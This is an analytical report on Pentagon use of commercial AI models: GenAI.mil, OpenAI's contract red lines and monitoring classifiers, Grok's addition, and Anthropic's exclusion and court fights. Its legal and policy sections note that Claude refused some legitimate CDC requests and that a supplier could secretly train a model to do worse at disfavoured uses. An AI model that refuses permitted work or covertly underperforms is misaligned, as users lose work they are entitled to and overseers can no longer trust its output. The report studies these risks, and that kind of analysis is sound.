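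The directive hardly applies to chatbots, because it excludes cyber tools and any system that isn't a weapon. If a model reads intelligence reports and suggests which building to strike, and an officer then orders the strike, the model probably isn't subject to the review.

Even these rules may not last. In January Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memo. His Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, which on its face includes the directive, though there is no public sign that it has done so. On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department doesn't appear to have published a new version. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate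 Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that the update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war.

The department has less power over the surveillance rules, but those rules leave a large gap. American agencies have bought people's location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst might need weeks to work out one person's habits and friends from such records, while a language model could do it for thousands of people. Such a programme might be lawful even though most people would call it mass surveillance. Trump's memorandum forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismissed the memorandum's language on civil liberties as "lip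 service".

### From a ban to the first contract

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then rewrote the policies and removed that phrase, but kept a ban on using its products to harm people or develop weapons. The new policies allowed projects such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

In October 2024 OpenAI published a framework for national security work, in which it still said its policies "prohibit the use of AI to cause harm". That December it agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on defences against drones. The agreement brought OpenAI's models close to a weapon, though a defensive one, for the first time.

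The June 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, paid for prototypes that the department wanted for both combat and office work. OpenAI said at the time that every use had to follow its usage policies. The GenAI.mil deployment is a separate arrangement for a finished product on unclassified networks, and OpenAI used the phrase "all lawful uses" to describe it. In the two years after it dropped the ban, the company went from listing what the military could not do to accepting, at least in public, whatever the law permits.

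### The agreement for classified networks

OpenAI reached its third arrangement with the department on 27 February 2026, just after the department moved to exclude Anthropic, which had refused the same term. It published parts of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" for the company's technology:

- no mass surveillance inside the United States
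- no directing of autonomous weapons
- no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system

The contract clauses contain exceptions that OpenAI's red lines do not. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes". It is barred from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause on automated decisions covers only those "that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules.

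Suppose the Navy wanted the model to direct armed drones that choose their own targets inside an area a commander has marked out. The red line would forbid this, but the clause would forbid it only if some other rule required human control in that case. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment, which the commander may have exercised by marking out the area. The clause's published wording therefore adds little or nothing to the department's own policy.

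OpenAI says the model runs only in the cloud. The company will not install it on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need that. This restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link. It matters less when the link works, and it doesn't stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets for people or other software to attack.

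The company also says the department can't loosen the limits by changing its rules, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on weapons and surveillance as they exist today. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control gives no date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question, which became more pressing once Trump ordered the rewrite.

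#### The surveillance amendments

The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraint. *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, published in Transformer, argued that OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance appeared "misleading at best".

On 2 March OpenAI announced new language that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

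The wording on purchased data is the clearest case of OpenAI obtaining a limit that seems to go beyond existing law. But the clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could read it as banning only what those laws already ban. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also weaken the limit. An analyst who searches a foreign suspect's messages will also read those of any American who wrote to the suspect, and the department could say it never meant to watch the American.

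#### Who would notice a breach

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. It runs classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. If the department broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

In a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) described a milder first step, which was to "work with the Department to remediate" any activity that breaks the rules. That is sensible for an honest mistake, but it leaves the outcome partly to the customer. Classifiers also work better for some red lines than for others. A request to fire a weapon is fairly easy to recognise, but a request to summarise 500 people's travel records might come from a personnel office checking expenses or from someone tracking protesters, and the text alone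 may not show which.

### Eight companies on classified networks

Other companies soon joined OpenAI on these networks. On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use", another version of Hegseth's term. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) counts only seven companies, omitting Oracle.

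The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 (IL6 and IL7). IL6 is for data up to Secret. Breaking Defense (2026) calls IL7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop also takes it to include top-secret data. Martin writes that both levels stop at Secret, but this is probably wrong, because IL7 would then have little purpose as a separate level. Breaking Defense treated all eight companies as already approved for these networks, but DefenseScoop could not establish whether they were, and the department did not answer its questions.

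Officials said the models would "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", so a model is most likely to affect combat on these networks. Much of the work there may still be routine. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the department is "a world of paper" and that the models could help with rigid forms and talking points. She also wanted the department to train users against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

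OpenAI's February limits seem to have remained in place after the May agreement, because the company told Amnesty eleven days later that the red lines were in its contract. OpenAI had asked the department to offer every supplier the same terms, but the department doesn't appear to have said whether the others have similar limits.

The new suppliers also weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. OpenAI's last resort is to end its contract, but that threat is weaker when the department can turn to several competitors. Emil Michael told CNBC that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and from the department's side he is right.

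### The June memorandum and the July principles

Trump's memorandum may conflict with the safeguards OpenAI described in February. He ordered agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI had said it keeps full control of its "safety stack" (the filters and other protections around the model) and updates its classifiers itself.

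Under a strict reading, the memorandum would require agencies to remove OpenAI's main technical safeguard, its filter, because refusing a request prevents one use of the system. A more natural reading is that Trump wanted to stop suppliers from switching off a whole system during a war or secretly changing how it behaves. A filter that officials know about and have approved would then be acceptable. Crowell & Moring take the harsher view that agencies must end contracts with companies that wish to limit the government's use of their products. But the memorandum targets companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the policy, so a single refusal would probably not be enough to end a contract.

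On 8 July, the day Hegseth's deadline for new contract language ran out, OpenAI published principles for all its national security work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that the principles apply to OpenAI's existing work with the department, which presumably includes GenAI.mil. OpenAI also wrote that its February restrictions were consistent with the principles.

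The principles are looser than the red line on weapons. OpenAI does not rule out offensive military operations or help with targeting, though it promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate large parts of targeting. It will not support weapons that find and attack targets by themselves "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters", which implies that it might support weapons that have both. OpenAI adds that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action".

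This doesn't necessarily contradict the February agreement, because a contract can be stricter than a company's general policy. But it suggests what OpenAI might accept in the next contract. Like the department's directive, OpenAI's position calls for appropriate human judgment and doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

The contract clauses hardly address the risk that a person will approve a decision without really making it. If an officer has 30 seconds to review each target a model suggests, and the model is nearly always right, the officer will soon approve everything. The principles handle this problem better. In them, OpenAI writes that judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal" and that it will consider whether reviewers have the time and understanding to intervene. It plans to build up precedents as it applies the principles, "like a common law system", but it promises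 to share them within the company, not with the public.

### Whether GenAI.mil is only for office work

Officials from both sides told Nextgov in August that they don't want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat, and there is good evidence that the site is mainly for office work. Hegseth's January memo lists it as an "Enterprise" project, separate from the warfighting and intelligence ones, and nearly all the uses that staff have described are paperwork.

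The Department of War's publicity gives a different impression. In its December launch release, the department called the tools "secure for operational use" and promised an era in which "every warfighter wields frontier AI as a force multiplier". In August it used "force multiplier" again and put planning first among ChatGPT Mil's uses. Some of this wording is habit. The department tends to call its whole workforce warfighters, and in security approvals "operational use" means real work as opposed to testing.

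Planning is harder to reconcile with the officials' statement about combat. An OpenAI official suggested using ChatGPT Mil to draft transport requirements, a task that is much the same for a logistician whether the cargo is office furniture or artillery shells. Troops have also used GenAI.mil to write orders. Office work and operations are not clearly separate in a headquarters, so the statement makes most sense if "combat" means choosing and attacking targets.

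Limits on data are the main barrier to using GenAI.mil for targeting. Target lists and the intelligence behind them are usually classified, and staff may not put classified material on an IL5 system such as GenAI.mil. Officials have said how they want the site used, but neither OpenAI nor the department has published a term that forbids combat uses on it, and "all lawful uses" would seem to permit them.

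Hegseth wants GenAI.mil on the classified networks as well. If ChatGPT Mil is added there too, staff could then use it with the classified data that targeting requires.

### OpenAI's case and its critics

OpenAI argues that the military needs strong AI because potential enemies are adopting it. In its letter to Amnesty, it called the use of AI in conflict "increasingly unavoidable" and said the real question was therefore how to limit the harm. It believes it can do more to limit that harm by taking part, since suppliers help set the technical norms for how governments use AI. It also says that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how a democracy defends itself.

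The argument that a refusal by OpenAI would have changed little is only half convincing. The department could still have bought models from Google or xAI, but that competition also makes it harder for OpenAI to insist on limits once it has joined. The surveillance amendments are the best evidence that a supplier can still win concessions after joining.

Critics reply that OpenAI obtained those amendments only because people complained. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the company first accepted the Pentagon's demand, then "hastily" added surveillance limits after its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced "massive internal and public backlash". Angry users pushed Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder, and Altman and other employees publicly answered questions on X. OpenAI says it added the language to make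 its principles "as clear as possible". But two days earlier it had written that it was "confident" the deal could not lead to mass surveillance, and if the first text had been that strong, OpenAI would hardly have needed to amend it so soon.

OpenAI later responded to its staff by holding listening sessions across the company before it published the July principles. It also brought in David Kris, a national security expert, for an independent view. The company hasn't published what employees said, so outsiders can't tell how many accepted the principles.

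Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy and a former senior Pentagon official, has argued that the military must also change. She called for a "workforce transformation" to make sure that people make the final decisions, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses 'appropriate human judgment' in AI* (2026). Her point is much the same as Kahn's about automation bias, and a contract can't provide the training this requires.

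Secrecy is harder to fix. On 2 July Senator Warren's office, in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), questioned the department's safeguards against misuse on classified networks and how little it tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools. OpenAI can't solve this by itself. In August it wrote in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it", and offered oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. This could help auditors who have never examined an AI system, but they would also be using products from a company whose work they may have to examine.

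OpenAI says it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This may be the most useful part of its position, because a new law would narrow "all lawful uses" for every supplier without any contract being renegotiated. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill, approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, that would put much of the weapons directive into law. Operators would need a way to stop a weapon, the department would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

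Even the Senate text doesn't specify what human judgment would involve, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. The text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival proposals, Liang notes, although existing law gives the department the most discretion in that area.

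## Grok's admission and Claude's exclusion

When the department announced ChatGPT in February, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that GenAI.mil could "potentially" add a fourth model, but wouldn't say whether that was likely. The outlet, which thought Grok was already on the site, expected the fourth to be Anthropic's Claude. This was reasonable, since the site had listed Claude as "coming soon" since December. But the department and Anthropic had been arguing over the terms for months, and 18 days after the ChatGPT announcement, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Claude.

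### Grok for Government

The Pentagon reached its agreement with xAI on December 22, 2025. Grok was added to GenAI.mil 252 days later, a wait seven weeks longer than ChatGPT's. After xAI's merger with SpaceX, the product's full name was Starshield AI's Grok for Government.

The launch announcement, as DefenseScoop quotes it, lists "deep-thinking inference" and three modes, Auto, Fast and Expert. Many recent models can work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, which tends to help with hard questions but takes longer. Presumably, Fast mode does less of this, Expert mode does more, and Auto mode lets the software choose.

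Grok also has customisable workspaces, projects that persist between sessions, and reusable "playbooks" meant to "capture and scale institutional knowledge". The department did not explain playbooks further. An office that always researches a market in the same six steps could probably save them as a playbook for new contracting officers to follow. That would make a playbook much like a custom GPT in ChatGPT Mil or an agent in Gemini. The department's examples of uses, in Quiroz-Gutierrez, are market research for acquisition staff and supply-chain management for logisticians, which the other two models can also help with.

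Grok may be faster than ChatGPT and Claude. In September, Emil Michael told reporters that troops using Maven, a military data system run by the software company Palantir, had found Grok "way faster" than both, according to Vincent. But Michael had a policy to defend, and he was talking about Maven, not GenAI.mil. He also didn't say whether the faster answers were as accurate.

### Objections to Grok

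Most of the objections concern the public version of Grok. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised hers in September 2025, when xAI had only its contract with the CDAO. She pointed to the chatbot's history of antisemitic output and questioned what sensitive government data the company would be able to see. SecureWorld lists later troubles:

- A British Labour MP filed a High Court claim in mid-2026, alleging that Grok had generated sexually explicit images of her without her consent.
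- French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether controversies over Grok's deepfakes had served to inflate xAI's valuation.
- Press reports described worries inside xAI about unresolved technical problems that let the model generate child sexual abuse material.

Not all of these problems apply to GenAI.mil. The department describes Grok for Government as a tool for text-heavy office work, and anyone who misused it would have logged in with an access card. The reports about images are mainly evidence about how carefully xAI tests its products before release.

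The antisemitic output is more relevant to office work. A hateful post is easy to recognise, but a model with the same prejudice might also describe a Jewish sergeant a little less warmly than others in draft evaluations, and nobody would notice from a single draft. The department could check for this by giving Grok hundreds of invented service records that differ only in name or religion and comparing the evaluations it writes. It doesn't appear to have published such a test for any of the three models.

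These objections have received little substantive reply. xAI and SpaceX did not respond to DefenseScoop on launch day. The department's wish to avoid depending on one supplier is a reason to have several models, but it doesn't explain why one should be Grok. Grok's IL5 clearance partly addresses Warren's question about data but has little bearing on what the model writes.

A fairer defence of Grok is that the department didn't have to use the public version unchanged. A government edition can have its own instructions and filters, and staff who distrust it can use Gemini or ChatGPT. The strength of that defence depends on how much the government edition differs from the public one, and neither xAI nor the department has said much about that.

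The Pentagon agreed to take Grok in December, when it still expected to have Claude as well. That timing doesn't quite fit the view, which SecureWorld attributes to some trade press commentators, that Grok's arrival meant exchanging a cautious supplier for one that puts speed first. But Pete Hegseth did link the two companies. In January, when he announced that the Pentagon would use Grok, he criticised AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and the press later learned that he meant Anthropic's.

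### A dispute that began with GenAI.mil

The dispute with Anthropic grew out of the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account and sets out the facts that neither side contested.

Claude's exclusion was not due to a lack of security clearance. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. Claude was authorised for IL5 data in June 2025, about eight months before work on ChatGPT Mil began, although it might still have needed further approval for GenAI.mil.

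Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed much that its public terms did not, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, when the two sides began to discuss GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

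Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael over the winter. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways existing law was not written to address. He also offered more than once to help the department switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice.

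Both restrictions existed only as written terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing those terms on the department's systems, so a violation by an officer would not have automatically shut Claude off.

The restriction on weapons would have made little difference on an unclassified site like GenAI.mil. The one on surveillance might have mattered more, since personal data bought from commercial brokers can be unclassified. But both sides were probably also concerned about precedent. If the department accepted exceptions for Claude, it could expect other suppliers to ask for their own, and if Anthropic dropped its limits for office work, it would find them harder to defend on classified networks.

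### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel a company to supply goods essential to national defence.

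These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to give up. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, because either one would have hurt Anthropic.

On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence.

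The negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here".

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls its use in this case unprecedented.

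| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert a system | A longer list of acts that also includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, a panel of three judges |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |

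On 26 March, Lin suspended the designation before her, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. But on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, which therefore remained in force throughout. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering in how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even Lin's injunction left the department free to switch suppliers lawfully.

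### Taking Claude off classified systems

In early March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. GenAI.mil was unaffected because Claude had never been on it. The removal work was on the classified systems, where Claude was built into software from Palantir and other contractors.

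On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of this work had moved to other models, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. If he was right, the department missed its deadline by a few weeks at most, which is quick for a change to so many systems. He said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. The department has not published test results that support this preference, and the users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude.

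The government didn't avoid Anthropic altogether in those months. In April, the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports in Lin's case file, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using it at about that time. An official could reasonably trust a model to look for software flaws and still not want it near a live operation. But in March Michael had described Anthropic as a "hostile party" that might hide "backdoors" in its model, and it is hard to see why anyone who believed that would let the company's software examine sensitive code.

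### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided nearly the whole case for Anthropic on 27 August, without a trial. She found that Hegseth had broken the law he relied on, denied the company a hearing, and punished it for what it had said in public.

The department's evidence had shrunk as the case went on. In a four-page memo of 2 March, the only explanation for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could do neither, because it hands over a finished model and then has no access to it. Within a month, the government had stopped relying on that claim and was arguing instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivering it. According to Lin, the government also conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

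Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth's post attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin treated these remarks as direct evidence of retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. No one in the department had called the two restrictions a security risk in the two years they had been in place, and the first threat to use the label came after newspapers had reported the dispute.

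The order of events also counted against the department. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael wrote the memo justifying it the following Monday. The law also requires the secretary to conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth's letter stated that none was, but Lin found nothing in the record about what alternatives he had considered.

The judge blocked Trump's order at the agencies that had carried it out and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose its AI supplier. SecureWorld suggested after the ruling that Claude might return to GenAI.mil, but the ruling did not oblige the department to offer it.

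### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law she had applied, so the two rulings conflict less over that law than their results suggest, though they do conflict over free speech.

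#### The majority

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority's argument depends mostly on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" in shaping what Claude will do, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

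Anthropic replied that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority didn't think that settled the matter, because Anthropic trains every new version and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department can refuse updates, but its model will then fall behind. If it accepts them, it also gets any refusals Anthropic has trained into the new version.

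Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions built into Claude had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one such case, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case supports the majority's point that a model can unexpectedly refuse legitimate work, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic wanted Claude to refuse.

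The other example was a sensitive military mission abroad. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in it, and that this made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. According to press reports in the record, the mission was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that he did not object to that use.

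On less drastic options, the majority thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. They also held that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance did no harm, since the department later sent the company its evidence, considered the reply and rejected it on 3 June.

The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Lin had considered much the same argument and found that the refusal alone would not have led to such a punishment. They disagree about what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly. His posts make Lin's answer easier to believe, but the February deadline was about a contract term, which supports the majority's answer.

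#### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken the word "manipulate" out of context. The law lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Courts often interpret an ambiguous word by the words around it, and Henderson concluded that here it means deliberate subversion and deceit, which doesn't describe a company that openly writes a restriction into its contract. She wrote that Congress did not aim the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

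She had signalled her view at the May hearing, where she called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). In her dissent, she also warned that whichever company took Anthropic's place would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her reading fits the rest of the list better. The majority's reading has plainer support in the phrase "any person", which suggests that Congress wanted this law to be broader than the older one. But "any person" describes who can pose a risk and doesn't settle what that person has to do. If ordinary product design can count as manipulation, it is hard to say which software suppliers would fall outside the law, since all of them decide what their products will and won't do.

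### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same panel or all of its active judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, excused the department for skipping the notice that Congress requires, allowed Anthropic less of a hearing than suspected foreign terrorist organisations get, and overlooked the evidence of retaliation in the department's own words. The Pentagon declined to comment.

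Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic before the panel, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges and, in a personal capacity, employees of OpenAI and Google. The number of briefs doesn't settle the legal question, but the support from OpenAI and Google employees shows that the worry extends to people who work for Anthropic's competitors. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

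Full appeals courts seldom rehear a case, but Anthropic may have a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, found three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and expected it to rehear this one, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, and neither side has announced a settlement. If the petition fails, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

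### The best case for each side

The department can reasonably argue that decisions about lawful uses of force should rest with people who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out the head of a software company. Amodei largely agreed, writing that the department makes military decisions, "not private companies".

The department also has a practical argument. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would be a terrible arrangement for an officer with missiles on the way. Even without such a call, a company that believes a use is wrong could train the next version of its model to be bad at it. Tests would probably reveal an outright refusal,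 but they could miss a model that does a slightly worse job.

Finally, the department couldn't solve the problem just by cancelling its own contract, because its contractors had built Claude into their products. A formal designation also covers those products, which is probably the best reason for doing more than buying another model.

Anthropic's case starts from what it knows about Claude. A manufacturer that believes its product will fail in a certain use ought to say so, especially if the failure could kill the wrong people. The company had told the department which two restrictions it was keeping, and the department had worked under both for two years. Anthropic could also point to the gap in surveillance law on purchased data.

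Anthropic also objects to the size of the punishment. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department could probably also have contractually required contractors to use something other than Claude in their products. Instead, Hegseth chose a label meant for saboteurs and tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

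The department's argument is strongest on which models it should buy, a choice Anthropic never disputed, and that is enough to justify leaving Claude off GenAI.mil. Anthropic's argument is strongest on the penalties, especially the ban on unrelated business, which even the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not restore. The risk from future versions is harder to judge. It is real, but it exists with every supplier, and accepting "all lawful uses" wouldn't have removed it, since the government's lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever its contract allowed. The department would probably answer that a company that has refused once is more likely to do this, but a company that intends to cheat has more reason to sign the contract quietly than to refuse openly.

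### Relying on several suppliers

Drawing a lesson from the dispute, Michael said in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model" for its classified work. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, troops would have been stuck with it. His "number one idea" was therefore to have several, because the leading company changes "every month" or perhaps every week.

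The same reasoning applies to GenAI.mil. Staff can use a second or third model during an outage, and the department can bargain harder over price if it can credibly threaten to leave a supplier. Having several suppliers also makes a refusal like Anthropic's less serious, which weakens the case for treating it as an emergency, at least on a site where replacing one chatbot with another disrupts relatively little.

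The worry about lock-in raised in December remains, because offering three products side by side does not make them work together. Staff can now save their methods as agents in Gemini, custom GPTs in ChatGPT Mil or playbooks in Grok. None of the suppliers has described a way to move these between products, so a unit that has spent months refining 20 Gemini agents would presumably have to rebuild them to switch. Many offices would therefore be tied to one supplier even though the department as a whole could change.

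It could reduce this problem by requiring a common format for instructions and reference documents, or by building its own layer between users and models, as Ask Sage did. Either would take work, and the suppliers have little reason to ask for either. More models also mean more security reviews and training courses. Most people will probably learn one chatbot and stay with it.

The other objection is that the companies compete on everything except the terms. A company that wants firm limits has to negotiate them within Hegseth's "any lawful use" term, as OpenAI tried to do, or give up the business. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it also has to consider that refusing could lead to a designation. Some companies may decide not to bid. Others may bid without disclosing their doubts about reliability, which would be worse for the department, because the people who trained a model often know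 best where it fails.

Michael's argument for variety also counts against excluding a leading developer. If the best model changes from month to month, the department will have to do without it whenever that model is Claude. He would presumably answer that a model with limits on its use is not the best one for a military, however well it scores. That answer is stronger for Maven than for GenAI.mil, where people mostly write memos.
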